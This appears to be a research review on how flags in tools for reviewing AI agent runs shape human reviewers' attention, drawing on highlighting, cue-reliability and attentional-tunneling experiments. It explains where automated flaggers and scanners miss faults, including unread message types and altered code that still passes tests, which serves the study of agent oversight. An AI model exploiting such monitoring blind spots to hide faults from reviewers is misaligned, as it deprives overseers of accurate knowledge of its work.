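# Cue reliability and attentional tunneling in layered views of AI agent runs

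## What a flag on an agent's step tells a reviewer

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by itself, calling tools such as a search engine or a command line and choosing its next action based on each result. The full record of what it did on one task is a run, also called a trajectory or a trace. Each step in a run is a message, a tool call or a tool's result. Software for reading runs often marks some steps with a badge, a colour or a warning. Any mark that singles out a step is a flag (experimenters who study attention would call it a cue), and the rule or model that places flags is the flagger. How much flags help a reviewer depends on how often the flagger is right and on what the reviewer does with the unflagged steps.

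### The run and its reviewer

Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers for *Atlas*. Their agents ran for anywhere from under half an hour to more than 19 hours. The interviewees did not watch the runs, and they needed between half an hour and more than two hours to make sense of the output. In the paper's opening example, a researcher returns in the morning to an agent that has processed more than 120 papers, run 46 experiments and written 166 reports. The agent also cut six model families to two and adopted a scoring threshold that threw out partially correct answers. The researcher can skip most of the steps but needs to know about those two choices, because they change what the findings mean. One interviewee discovered only by accident that an agent had set a sample limit of 20 instead of 2,000.

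The usual log of an agent run is hard to read. *AgentStepper* (2026), which presents a debugger for software-writing agents, describes it as a single long sequence of prompts, responses, tool calls and outputs. An obvious remedy is a display that shows a few phases, each of which opens to show its steps. *Marathoner* (2026) includes instructions for a model to divide a run this way, although it uses the phases in a reward calculation. The model is to group consecutive actions that pursue the same intermediate objective, such as debugging one failure, and to start a new phase when the objective, strategy or type of work changes substantially.

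In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent's interface that folds steps under summaries. They write that a list detailed enough to expose errors is too long to read, while a summary of the process can hide them. Marks on individual steps seem to offer a way around this. *AgentClick* (2026) puts each step of an agent's plan on a card labeled with the step's type, such as file operation or code execution, so that users can scan the cards and pick the ones that need a closer look. Because every card has a type label, users still have to choose which steps to check, whereas a flag marks a step that someone or something has already chosen.

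### Who sets the flags

The simplest flagger is a fixed rule. *Scanners*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software Inspect, gives the example of a scanner that searches an agent's messages for the words "password", "secret" and "token". Meridian Labs' *Grep Scanner*, from the manual of the companion package Inspect Scout, describes this kind of matching as fast and deterministic, so the same text always gets the same flag. The flag shows only that the string occurs. A rule that looks for "error" will also flag a message in which the agent reports that it found no error.

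A second language model can handle vaguer questions. In another UK AISI example, a model reads the transcript and answers whether a misconfigured environment kept the agent from completing its task. In the viewer that Meridian Labs documents, a reviewer can open such a result to see the model's explanation, with links to the relevant messages. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, give the second model the wider job of picking out decisions that a user should verify, using evidence scattered across messages, tool results and intermediate files. These decisions may not be wrong. For example, dropping incomplete records from a dataset can be reasonable and still change which population the analysis describes. Such a flag marks a decision for the reviewer to judge, and a reviewer who reads it as a claim that the agent made an error will dismiss it as a false alarm.

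Tests are a third source of flags. A failed test is fairly firm evidence that something is wrong, but the flag lands on the step that ran the test, and the mistake may be forty steps earlier. Passed tests are usually trusted too much. Sun and colleagues built SilentSwap, a collection of altered programs in which every alteration departs from the documented behaviour but the existing tests still pass. In their example, an evaluation script that should count exact matches instead counts answers with similar meaning. A display that flags only failed tests would leave all of these alterations unmarked.

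### A step with no flag

Often no scanner has examined an unmarked step, so a missing flag doesn't mean the step passed. According to UK AISI, a scanner often returns a result only for transcripts where it detects something, so it normally returns nothing, and a setting controls which kinds of message it reads. The password scanner above reads only the agent's own messages, so it would miss a password printed in a tool's output. The model-based scanner in Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* drops system messages (the standing instructions given to the agent) by default, and users can make it drop the agent's reasoning and tool calls too. Unless the display records these exclusions, the excluded steps look the same as steps the scanner read and did not flag.

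Other fields distinguish between a check that passed and one that never ran. NIST's *Specification for the Extensible Configuration Checklist Description Format (XCCDF) Version 1.2*, a 2011 format for security checklists from the US standards institute, uses "pass" only when a system satisfied every condition of a rule. It has separate results for a rule that the checking engine did not evaluate, a rule that does not apply, and a check that hit an error before it finished. OpenTelemetry's *Tracing API*, a standard for recording what software does, gives each operation the default status "Unset" and reserves "Ok" for operations that a developer or operator has validated as successful. Under this standard, the libraries that record operations should generally not set "Ok" themselves. The absence of an error status in such a trace therefore does not show that an operation passed a check.

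In *Change draft for #317*, a 2019 discussion at the standards body OASIS about a format for code analysis results, one participant distinguishes a tool that proves there is no violation from a tool that detects none but cannot prove there is none. Most flaggers of agent runs can only do the latter. "Checked and clear" therefore means that the flagger examined the step and raised nothing, but it may have missed a problem. "Never checked" means that there is no result.

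### Two hundred steps, four of them faulty

Suppose a run has 200 steps and 4 of them are faulty, meaning that the agent made a mistake a reviewer would want to correct. The base rate, the share of all steps that are faulty, is 2%. The flagger marks 75% of faulty steps (its hit rate) and 5% of sound steps (its false-alarm rate). A faulty step that it leaves unmarked is a miss. These rates give the following average counts, which may not be whole numbers.

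| | Flagged | Not flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Sound | 9.8 | 186.2 | 196 |
| All | 12.8 | 187.2 | 200 |

Of the 12.8 flagged steps, 3 are faulty, or about 23%. This share is the flagger's precision. Psychologists know it as the positive predictive value, and Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, define it as the probability that there is a signal given that there was an alert. It follows by Bayes' theorem from the other three numbers. With h for the hit rate, f for the false-alarm rate and b for the base rate:

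precision = h × b / (h × b + f × (1 − b)) = 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.049) ≈ 0.23

Even a false-alarm rate of 5% produces more false flags than correct ones here, because it applies to 196 steps while the hit rate applies to only 4. On runs of the same length, the same flagger would have a precision of 62.5% with 20 faulty steps and 7% with one. Precision measured on one collection of runs is therefore a poor estimate of precision on another collection with fewer faults.

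Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. This flagger is right about 95% of the steps, but one that never flagged anything would be right about 98%. Studies also use "reliability" for different measures. Wiczorek and colleagues describe their cues by predictive values. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, describe theirs by how often the cue circles the target when a target is present, which is closer to a hit rate. On the 200-step run, the same flagger has a predictive value of 23% and a hit rate of 75%.

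The flags are still useful. Thirteen steps picked at random would contain a quarter of a fault on average, while the thirteen or so flagged steps contain three. But one faulty step remains among the roughly 187 unflagged ones. An unflagged step has a 99.5% chance of being sound (the negative predictive value), mostly because of the base rate. Even without a flagger, a step would have a 98% chance of being sound. If the flagger's misses are independent of one another, it catches all four faults in only 32% of such runs.

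Now suppose the flagger doesn't check 50 of the 200 steps, say because someone set it to skip tool results, and that faults are as common in those steps as elsewhere. A step that the flagger checked and left unmarked has about a 0.5% chance of being faulty. An unchecked step has a 2% chance, nearly four times as high. If the display leaves both kinds of step blank, the reviewer can't tell them apart. Skipping the 50 steps also lowers the hit rate over the whole run from 75% to about 56%.

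### What the reviewer does with a flag, or without one

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes compliance with a warning system, which is acting when a flag appears, from reliance on it, which is relaxing when none appears. As Wiczorek and colleagues describe Meyer's analysis, compliance should depend only on the system's positive predictive value and reliance only on its negative predictive value. Whether people keep the two responses separate is a question for experiments.

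On the 200-step run, how far a reviewer should comply with a flag depends on the action they would take. Opening a flagged step takes a minute or two, which a 23% chance of a fault easily justifies. Rejecting the agent's work because of one flag would be a mistake about three times in four. Full reliance, which here means skipping every unflagged step, saves more than nine tenths of the reading and misses one fault on average. That is an excellent trade if the fault is a misspelt comment, but if it is a sample limit of 20 where the design called for 2,000, the reviewer has approved a worthless experiment.

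Reviewers can overlook the fourth fault in different ways, which the literature names separately. One is attentional tunneling, a term from aviation. Wickens (2005), in *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management*, treats it as one cause of breakdowns in how people divide their time between tasks. Begault, Christopher and colleagues (2016), in *A Touchpad-Based Method for Inducing Attentional Tunneling*, quote the full definition: the allocation of attention to one channel of information, one diagnosis or one goal "for a duration that is longer than optimal", given the expected cost of what the person neglects meanwhile. Their example is the Eastern Airlines accident of 1972, in which the crew was preoccupied with a landing-gear problem and ignored audible warnings about the aircraft's descent. Because the definition takes the cost of neglect into account, long attention to one thing is not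 tunneling by itself, and a reviewer may be right to spend forty minutes on the step that ruined the run.

Moher and colleagues use the term "early quitting" for when a person stops searching sooner than they would have without a conspicuous item in the display. The person takes in less of the display and is more likely to miss a target elsewhere in it. They distinguish this from attentional capture, in which a conspicuous item draws the eye and delays finding the target but does not make the person stop searching early.

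General over-trust in automation is broader than either. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call reliance appropriate when users accept correct AI outputs and reject incorrect ones; accepting incorrect ones is over-reliance. (Their "reliance" covers any dependence on the system's output and is broader than Meyer's.) Over-trust can cause tunneling, and Wickens counts automation-induced complacency among the conditions that produce it, but each can occur without the other.

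Three reviewers might miss the same fault at step 140 for different reasons. The first spends the whole hour on a cluster of flags around step 30 and never reaches step 140. The second finds two faults among the flagged steps, feels finished after twenty minutes and closes the run. The third reads step 140 but accepts it because it has no flag. A reminder to keep looking could help the second reviewer, but it would not help the third, who did look at the step.

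### From pictures to transcripts

Most of the evidence on how cues steer people comes from visual search, where someone looks for a known kind of item in a picture and answers within seconds. Reading an agent's run differs in ways that could matter. A fault in a run may not have a recognizable appearance. One researcher interviewed by Suh and colleagues described a single incorrect if-statement that invalidated an entire experiment, and caught it only because the result looked suspicious to a specialist in the field. The evidence for a fault may also be spread over several steps that are each harmless when read alone. The work takes hours, and a reviewer who is unsure can rerun the code.

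So the transfer needs an argument. Both tasks offer more material than the person will examine, mark part of it, and give no signal when the last target has been found, so the person has to decide when to stop. Moher and colleagues make a similar argument for medicine. They write that radiologists use the same "human search engine" as untrained observers, so artificial displays can expose mechanisms that matter in the clinic. But their argument extends findings from one kind of image to another, and a transcript is less like an artificial display than a medical image is. The transfer is probably safest for choosing which steps to open and when to stop opening them, since a reviewer does this by scanning a display. It is much weaker for judging whether an opened step is sound, which takes reading and knowledge of the task.

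## How highlighting changes the order of search

A flag's most direct effect is that the reviewer opens the marked steps first and the others later, if at all. Researchers studied this effect in the 1980s on computer screens of digits, words and menu options, and their early results conflicted.

### Faster in some experiments, slower in others

Highlighting has sped up search in some studies and slowed it in others. Conejo (1998), in *The Effects of Highlighting, Validity, and Feature Type on Air-to-Ground Target Acquisition*, cites work in which colour cut search times by up to 70%. Hicks (2007), in *Highlighting Validity and Placement of Risk Information*, describes a 1985 experiment by Gomberg in which people looked for one digit among four others while a box, blinking or reverse video (swapped text and background colours) marked one of the five. All three kinds of mark made the search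 slower than no mark. Fisher and Tan (1987), in *Highlighting and Search Strategy Considerations in Computer-Generated Displays*, pointed out that such slowdowns had appeared in displays with few options, and asked whether they would persist with many more.

In 1989 the same two researchers published *Visual Displays: The Highlighting Paradox*, which tried to reconcile the findings. Gomberg had not used colour, and the highlight may have been wrong too often to be worth following. In their first experiment the highlight fell on the target half the time. Hicks reports that colour did better than blinking or reverse video but no better than a plain display. In the second experiment the highlight was always right, and people became faster. Johnson, Liao and Tse (2003) summarize the conclusion in *The Effect of Symbology Location and Format on Attentional Deployment*. Whether highlighting helps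 depends on its type, its validity and the probability that people look at the highlighted items first.

Studies don't agree on how to rank types of highlighting. Spoto and Babu (1989), in *Highlighting in Alphanumeric Displays*, compared two methods for single-colour screens and found reverse video, which did poorly in the other experiments, significantly faster than extra brightness. They also suggest that heavy use of reverse video may help people search the unhighlighted items systematically, presumably because those items then stand out as a group.

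Highlighting validity is the probability that the target is among the highlighted items. When there is a single target, validity equals the hit rate, so readers can infer little about a flagger's precision from the validity figures in these experiments.

### Counting inspections

A simple model shows when highlighting should save time. Suppose a display has N items, of which h are highlighted and exactly one is the target. The highlighting has validity p. The person inspects the highlighted items in random order, then the others in random order. They never inspect an item twice, and they recognize the target as soon as they inspect it.

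If the target is highlighted, the person finds it after (h + 1)/2 inspections on average. If it is not, they go through all h highlighted items and then, on average, about half of the rest, which makes h + (N − h + 1)/2, or (N + h + 1)/2. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

expected inspections = p × (h + 1)/2 + (1 − p) × (N + h + 1)/2 = (N + h + 1 − pN)/2

Without highlighting, a search takes (N + 1)/2 inspections on average. Highlighting therefore saves (pN − h)/2 inspections, which is positive whenever the validity p exceeds h/N, the share of items highlighted. Marks placed at random would have a validity of h/N, so any highlighting that does better than chance saves some inspections, even if it is usually wrong. A flagger meets this condition when its hit rate exceeds its false-alarm rate.

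A correct highlight saves (N − h)/2 inspections, while an incorrect one adds only h/2. With five digits and one highlight, that is two inspections saved or half an inspection added. At 50% validity the average saving is only three quarters of an inspection, which a small drawback of the highlighting itself could cancel. For example, Conejo mentions that people can read a flashing item only while it is on. In a list of 200 items with one highlight, a correct highlight saves 99.5 inspections, and an incorrect one still adds only half an inspection. The effect of list size may explain much of the paradox, since the discouraging results came from tiny displays.

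In the 200-step run with a single fault, 13 flags and a validity of 75%, a reviewer who couldn't see the flags would inspect 100.5 steps on average to find the fault. One who opened the flagged steps first would inspect 32 on average, but hardly any search would take about 32 inspections. The average is 7 if the fault is flagged and 107 if it isn't, which at a minute per step is 7 minutes or about an hour and three quarters.

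Steps in a run are harder to inspect separately than digits are. A tool call at step 140 may make sense only to someone who has read the steps around it. If the reviewer must also read the steps immediately before and after each flagged step, h grows from 13 to as many as 39. The average then rises to 45 inspections, still less than half the average without flags.

The model also assumes that people search until they find the target. That was reasonable for Gomberg's participants, who knew that one of the five digits was right, but a reviewer does not know whether the run contains a fault. The average search takes 32 inspections, and almost 27 of those come from the one case in four where the fault has no flag. A reviewer who gives up after the 13 flagged steps needs only 8.5 inspections on average and finds the fault 75% of the time. Stopping there is understandable because it is so much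 less work, so flags can lead reviewers to end the search too soon.

### The published model

In *Minimizing the Time to Search Visual Displays*, Fisher, Coury and colleagues (1989) studied which options to highlight in the long lists that office workers often searched, so that the average search would be as short as possible. They built a mathematical model of the search and tested it in an experiment that varied the type of highlighting, the number of highlighted options and the probability that the target was among them. The results were broadly consistent with the model, and the researchers used it to develop procedures for choosing the best subset of options to highlight.

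In the simple count above, highlighting one more item raises p by q, that item's own chance of being the target, and raises h by one, so the saving changes by (qN − 1)/2. The best subset is therefore every item whose chance is above the average, 1/N. In a 200-step run with one fault, this means every step with more than a 0.5% chance of being the faulty one. A flagger tuned to this rule might mark dozens of steps. The rule depends on the reviewer still opening all of them before anything else, which seems doubtful when nearly all the flags are false alarms.

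As Conejo describes the published model, a person searches the highlighted options first, then the entire display if the target is not among them. If they still have not found it, they check the highlighted options again before answering that the target is absent. Read literally, "the entire display" includes the highlighted options. In the 200-step run, a reviewer who searched this way would need 113.5 inspections to find an unflagged fault, against 107 in the simple count, and 33.6 on average. The validity at which flags begin to save inspections would rise from 6.5% to about 12%. On a run with no fault, the reviewer would make 226 inspections, compared with 200 in a single pass without flags, so flags on such a run can only add inspections unless the reviewer stops early.

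In the experiment, again according to Conejo, people looked for a target word among other words. The highlight fell on the target 75% of the time in one condition (75% validity) and 25% of the time in the other, and otherwise on a random other word. People were slower at 25% validity than at 75%, but faster at both levels than with no highlighting. They were slower at 25% even when the target was absent. The order of search doesn't obviously explain that, because someone who checks every word before answering "absent" checks the same number of words at either validity. Perhaps people who had learned to distrust the highlights checked more carefully before they gave up.

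Conejo concludes from this and related studies that validity should be at least 50%. That threshold is hard to reconcile with the gain at 25%, and the count above doesn't support it either. The break-even point depends on the display's size and how much of it is highlighted, so no single percentage suits all displays.

### Whether people look at the highlights first

So far the person always starts with the highlighted items. Suppose instead that they do so with probability a, and otherwise ignore the highlighting and search in random order. Then

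expected inspections = (N + 1)/2 − a × (pN − h)/2

In the 200-step run, the expected number of inspections is 100.5 − 68.5a, where a is the probability that the reviewer starts with the flagged steps. A reviewer who does so half the time needs about 66 inspections on average. The value of a affects the size of the gain or loss from flagging, but not whether it is a gain or a loss. A reviewer could also leave the flagged steps until last, which saves inspections when the flags are worse than chance and wastes them otherwise.

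Fisher and Tan's two experiments partly tested this term. Someone who always looks at the highlighted item first should answer trials with a correct highlight equally fast, however reliable the other highlights in the session are. People answered these trials faster when validity was 100% than when it was 50%, which suggests that at 50% they did not always look at the highlighted item first.

Tamborello and Byrne (2007), in *Fast Learning in a Simple Probabilistic Visual Environment*, returned to the same task, in which a row of five digits contains one target and, on some trials, one digit appears in red. In an earlier experiment, they had given different groups validities from 0% to 100%. At 100%, where the red digit was always the target, people took an average of 602 milliseconds on the highlighted trials. Tamborello and Byrne estimated that a person would need about 300 milliseconds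 to look straight at the red digit and about 900 to search the whole row. An average near 600 would fit people who looked at the red digit first only about half the time. They pose this as a question and allow that people may have been doing something their computer model leaves out. The true share was probably higher than half, because the 300 milliseconds is a best case.

Their later experiment, with 109 students, changed the validity of the highlights partway through without telling the students, for example from 84% to 16% or the reverse. They measured reliance on the highlights by how much slower people were after a wrong highlight than after a right one. This gap adjusted to the new validity very quickly, and whether the change came after two blocks of 60 trials or after four made no reliable difference. The gap seemed to shrink faster after a drop in validity than it grew after a rise,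 but the experiment was too small to settle that.

Reviewers of agent runs are unlikely to adapt so quickly. The students completed hundreds of trials in less than half an hour, and in every trial they found out whether the red digit was the right one. A reviewer might see only a few runs in a day. When they open a flagged step and find nothing wrong, they learn something about the flagger's false alarms, but they may never find out about an unflagged fault they skipped.

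### Shuttle displays, web pages and cockpits

In *Display Format and Highlighting Validity Effects on Search Performance*, Rudisill, O'Brien and colleagues (1991) tested highlighting on two real Space Shuttle displays. They used the existing, poorly formatted version of each display and a version redesigned according to interface guidelines. According to Conejo, participants answered questions about values on the screen, and half of the highlights were valid. On the existing displays, valid highlighting sped up the search and invalid highlighting did not slow it. On the redesigned displays, neither made a reliable difference.

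Highlighting helps less when a good layout already guides people's search. The raw log of an agent run is closer to the badly formatted screens in the Shuttle experiment, so flags probably help most there and add less to a view that already groups steps sensibly. Nobody has shown this by repeating the experiment with agent transcripts.

Hicks tested web pages, which have more text. Sixty people searched the risk information on prescription-drug sites for keywords such as "nausea" or "hair loss". Each page had three paragraphs, and the last was visible only after scrolling. Colour highlighted the keyword, a different word, or nothing. For half of the participants, the keyword was always on the page. The other half had to decide whether it was there, and the figures for them cover only the pages that contained it.

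| Colour highlight | Time, keyword always present | Correct | Time, keyword present or absent | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the keyword | 6.2 s | 99% | 4.2 s | 98% |
| None | 20.0 s | 94% | 12.8 s | 71% |
| On another word | 19.4 s | 95% | 13.4 s | 68% |

A correct highlight cut the time by about two thirds. An incorrect one did no measurable harm in either task, with one exception. In the task where the keyword might be absent, when it was in the top paragraph, accuracy was 53% with a wrong highlight and 63% with none. Hicks suspects fatigue, since this task had twice as many pages, and asks for a replication.

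The lack of a slowdown is about what the inspection count predicts. One wrongly coloured word adds half an inspection on average, whatever the length of the page, and an experiment of this size could not detect that. Wrong flags on an agent run can cause a much longer delay, because a glance at a coloured word takes a fraction of a second, while inspecting a flagged step may take a minute or more. Thirteen flags that all miss the fault add 6.5 of these inspections on average.

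The accuracy figures matter more for reviewers. With no highlighting, people who knew the keyword was on the page found it 94% of the time and took 20 seconds. People who were unsure whether it was there took about 13 seconds and missed it on 29% of the pages that contained it. Different people did the two tasks, but the second group most likely gave up sooner. Like that group, reviewers of agent runs don't know whether what they are looking for is there.

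Johnson and colleagues studied a case in which highlighting carried no information. Eight students searched a cockpit traffic display for one aircraft among nine, either the one on a collision course or the one with an even-numbered flight level. About half of the symbols were bright, and the target was equally likely to be bright or dim. Someone who checked all the bright symbols first would find a bright target after about three inspections and a dim one after about seven. The students found bright and dim targets equally fast, so they apparently did not search the bright symbols first. *The Influence of Brightness Highlighting on Eye Movements within a Cockpit Display*, a partial replication that also tracked eye movements, found instead that people who searched a mixture of bright and dim aircraft took longer and looked at more places than people whose display was all bright or all dim.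 Its explanation is that participants had fewer trials than in the first study, and that meaningless highlighting is a burden early in a task. If so, people can learn to ignore such highlighting, but a reviewer who opens a new tool full of coloured badges will not have learned to ignore them yet.

Conejo's own experiment had the least encouraging results. Eighteen student pilots flew simulated approaches with an electronic map that sometimes highlighted the target, and 60% of these highlights were correct. The pilots then had to identify the target in the scene ahead. Correct highlighting did not make them significantly faster or more accurate. Their scores showed a weak upward trend, which Conejo attributes to greater confidence in answers that were already correct. Wrong highlighting made performance worse. Conejo recommends against highlighting targets unless the highlighting is guaranteed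 to be accurate.

The results probably differ from those for the web pages because people had to do different things once they reached the marked item. A web reader looking for "nausea" can see at once that a coloured word is not the right one. In Conejo's study, wrong highlights fell on a nearby object that resembled the target, and sometimes the real target was missing from the scene. Judging a step in an agent's run is more like the pilots' task than the web readers'. A reviewer may need several minutes to decide whether a flagged step is wrong, and the inspection count doesn't measure any influence the flag has on that decision.

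### Salience, effort, expectancy and value

In the formula, a is a single number with no account of where it comes from. A model called SEEV, developed by the psychologist Christopher Wickens to describe how people scan a workplace such as a cockpit, offers one. It names four things that determine how strongly an area attracts the eye. Salience is how much the area stands out. Effort is the cost of moving attention there from where it is now. Expectancy is how likely the person thinks it is that the area will offer new information, and value is how much that information matters. In its usual additive form, with a weight for each term:

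attractiveness = s × salience − ef × effort + ex × expectancy + v × value

Steelman, McCarley and Wickens (2016), in *Theory-based Models of Attention in Visual Workspaces*, present models of this kind as a way for designers to narrow down possible layouts. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009) describe the model's use in a NASA simulation of human operators to predict where a person will look. In a study of pilots in a simulated 747 cockpit, Wickens, Sebok and Bzost report a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and actual distribution of attention. This is strong support for using the model in cockpits, but expectancy there largely means how often an instrument changes, and nothing changes in a finished run. For a reviewer, expectancy has to mean the chance that a step holds something they don't yet know.

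A red badge raises a step's salience whether or not the flagger is right. A button that jumps to the next flag reduces the effort of reaching flagged steps, while folding the other steps into closed groups increases the effort of reaching them. Both changes push the reviewer toward the flags even if the badge is small and grey. Expectancy should follow the flagger's record, so after twenty flags that revealed no problem, a reviewer will expect little from the next one. Tamborello and Byrne's students show that expectancy can adjust quickly when feedback is immediate.

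A step in which the agent sets the sample size or chooses a scoring rule has high value, with or without a badge, because a mistake there would spoil everything after it. A reviewer trying to catch the most serious faults would go by expectancy and value alone, so the display works best when the steps that stand out and open easily are also the ones most likely to contain a serious mistake. Flags that mark only what is easy to detect, such as the word "error", will often highlight the wrong steps.

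Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) applied an extended version of the model to failures of noticing and compared its predictions with data from 25 studies of how often pilots missed unexpected, safety-critical events. In their account, the dangerous events are those that do not stand out, that nobody expects, and that happen away from where the pilot is looking. An unflagged fault inside a closed group is much the same. It has no badge, it takes extra clicks to reach, and the reviewer has been given no reason to expect it. Only its value could draw the reviewer there, and the reviewer would have to recognize that value before opening the step.

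## Attentional tunneling in cued target search

A reviewer who follows flags may miss something more important that has no flag. Psychologists at the University of Illinois studied a version of this problem in the late 1990s for the US Army, which was interested in helmet-mounted displays. These displays project symbols, such as an arrow pointing to a target, onto the wearer's view of the world. The researchers wanted to know whether people following the arrow would overlook other targets.

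### A nuclear device next to a tank

In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998), 16 people, half of them military, sat in a room whose walls showed still images of hilly terrain. Every scene contained a tank, a soldier or a land mine, but participants did not know which to look for. They pressed a button when they found the target and then reported its compass bearing. During the search, they also had to watch a bar on a simulated helmet display and press another button whenever it passed a marker.

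An arrow pointed to every tank and half of the mines, but never to a soldier. The arrows were always accurate. One trial in ten also contained a nuclear device, placed within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. The device had no arrow, but it contrasted with the terrain more than the other targets did, and participants knew that reporting it took priority. The researchers call it the unexpected target, although "rare" might be a better word, since it appeared in about 40 of each participant's 400 trials.

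Participants found the tanks and soldiers on about 98% of trials. They found the device on 72% of trials when it was near a soldier, and on 53% when it was near a tank that had an arrow.

Only mines appeared both with and without an arrow, so they give the cleanest measure of the arrow's effect. People found the marked mines much faster, but they did not find reliably more of them. The arrow saved time on the ordinary targets, but people missed more of the important ones. By the design's trial counts, about one in seven scenes with a tank or a soldier also held a device. If the arrow caused the whole 19-point difference, it led to about 2.7 more missed devices per 100 scenes with a tank, which outweighs the few seconds saved on each search.

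Soldiers and civilians showed the same pattern, so the experiment provides no evidence that military training protects against the effect. With eight people in each group, however, it could have missed a modest difference.

A 1999 paper from the same group compared the helmet display with a handheld one. *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024) summarizes this line of work as showing that cues helped people find expected targets but drew them away from rarer, more important ones, especially on more immersive displays. The 1998 results don't quite fit the claim about immersion. Some participants saw symbols that stayed fixed to the terrain as they turned their heads, which is arguably more immersive than symbols fixed to the screen. These participants found the device more often than the others did, but the difference was reliable only when the device was near a soldier.

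### Cues that are right three times in four

The arrow in the 1998 experiment was always right, which no tool that flags agent steps can match. Yeh and Wickens (2000), in *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, compared cues that were always right with cues that were right 75% of the time. Sixteen military personnel looked for camouflaged targets while doing a second task that involved recognizing the terrain. Half steered through the landscape, and the other half watched a route someone else had steered. Yeh and Wickens's journal paper, *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), describes the task as piloting an unmanned aircraft.

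Cues again helped people find expected targets and drew their attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were smaller when the cues were less reliable. People found an unexpected target near a cued object more often when they had learned that the cues could be wrong.

This creates a trade-off for anyone building a flagger. Suppose a flagger detects only failed commands, and its developers remove most of its false alarms. Each flag will be more useful to reviewers, but they may also become worse at noticing faults the flagger doesn't detect, such as a changed scoring rule. Making flags deliberately unreliable would be a poor remedy, because reviewers would lose help with the faults the flagger can find. But higher precision does not guarantee that reviewers will catch more faults overall.

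The experiment tested only two levels of reliability, so it doesn't show how far below 75% the effect extends. The flagger in the 200-step example has a precision of 23%, and a reviewer who has opened a few dozen of its flags may not trust it enough to tunnel at all.

The researchers also thought that a realistic scene or active control of the flight might make people trust the cues more. *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (Yeh, 2000) reports that neither directly influenced trust. Controlling the flight placed heavier demands on people, which affected how they performed with unreliable cues, and realistic scenery made the targets harder to see.

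### Vague cues and crowded displays

A cue can also correctly signal that a target is present but point slightly away from it. In *Head-Up vs. Head-Down*, Yeh, Wickens and colleagues (2001) had people search terrain with a helmet or handheld display and varied how closely the cue pointed to the target. Cues still helped overall, but detection was slightly worse when they were off by more than 7.5 degrees. In a later test with soldiers, Graybeal likewise found large benefits from search cues and worse performance when the cues pointed slightly away from the target.

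A flag on a failed test is imprecise in this way, because the mistake lies in an earlier step. It is still useful if it narrows the search. A reviewer who knows that the fault is somewhere in a stretch of 40 steps can leave the other 160 until later. Imprecision might also have a benefit. In the 2001 experiments, less precise cues lowered people's trust, and after the cueing unexpectedly failed, people with lower trust spread their attention more widely on the following trials. Warden reviews related work in which a small, exact cue was best when it was reliable, and a broader one was best when it was often wrong. That would favour having a weak flagger mark a stretch of the run rather than a single step.

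Yeh, Merlo and colleagues (2003), in *Head Up versus Head Down*, studied how other information on the display affected target search. When the helmet display showed little, it helped people find cued targets because they didn't have to look down at a handheld screen, whether the cues were precise or imprecise. It didn't help them find uncued targets. When the researchers added irrelevant information, the helmet display became worse than the handheld one, and its disadvantage grew with the amount of data people had to inspect.

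Part of that drop in performance came from symbols covering parts of the scene. Badges in a transcript viewer normally sit beside the text and hide nothing, but they still take time to read. If each step has a type label, a duration, a token count and perhaps a flag, the reviewer has a lot to look at before reaching the step itself.

### Capture, trust and expectation

People missed a conspicuous nuclear device a few degrees away from a tank. One explanation is that a bright symbol captures and holds the eye. If capture were the main cause, a dimmer symbol would help people notice the device, and how often the symbol was right would matter little.

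The 1998 data are hard to explain by capture alone. The experimenters placed the device where it would probably come into view as people turned toward the target. When participants found the device, they found it sooner near a tank with an arrow than near a soldier. The arrow was therefore directing them to the area around the device, even when they missed it. People did not find fewer devices when a frame appeared directly over the tank than when it appeared at a fixed place on the screen. This counts against the possibility that the tank's marker held their attention once they arrived, because a frame on the tank should have held it more strongly.

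Trust explains the reliability results better. Someone who believes the arrow may stop examining the scene for themselves, and someone who has seen it fail will look around more. The wider attention that followed a failure in the 2001 experiments is consistent with this. But even a perfect record on tanks is no evidence about whether there is a nuclear device nearby, so a person who trusted the arrow only as far as its record justified would search for the device just as hard. Trust can explain the misses only if people extend it from what the cue covers to what it doesn't. A reviewer could easily make this mistake with a flagger that has an excellent record on failed commands and no record on sampling decisions.

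Longer searches could also explain the reliability results. When an arrow points to the wrong place, the person has to search the scene, which gives them more chances to come across the unexpected target. This would raise detection even if their trust in the cue did not change. Comparing only the trials on which the cue was right would help to separate this explanation from a change in trust.

The third explanation is that people who have found a tank have little reason to expect anything else, since six times out of seven there is nothing else to find. Much of the failure evidently doesn't depend on a cue. Even with no arrow in the scene, people missed the device 28% of the time, although they almost never missed the less conspicuous soldiers when those were the only target.

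The rules of the task encouraged it, too. Each trial ended with the first target that the participant reported, so the device was competing with the other target to be noticed first. It won 72 to 28 against the soldier, which is odds of about 2.6, and 53 to 47 against the tank, which is odds of about 1.1. Suppose that each target has a constant chance of being noticed from moment to moment, that people report whichever they notice first, and that a tank without an arrow is as hard to find as a soldier. Then

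required speed-up = (72/28) / (53/47) ≈ 2.3

The arrow would only have to make the tank 2.3 times as quick to find, relative to the device, to produce the whole drop in detection. That is plausible in an experiment where searches took roughly 5 to 15 seconds and arrows greatly shortened them. On this account, people notice fewer unexpected objects because their searches are shorter, not because their attention narrows.

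So the 19-point difference measures more than tunneling. Low expectation and the early end of the trial could account for most of it, and the later experiments suggest that trust also contributes. Capture has the weakest support of the three. The choice of remedy depends on the cause, because toning down a badge's colour would not help a reviewer who has stopped expecting to find anything.

### Following a wrong arrow

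In *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) tested 56 people in a room containing 48 objects. Participants saw the target object before each trial, then searched for it either without help or with one of three cues in an augmented-reality headset: an arrow pointing to the object, a small map with its position highlighted, or a picture of it that stayed in view. The cue was always right for one group and wrong on 17% of trials for the other.

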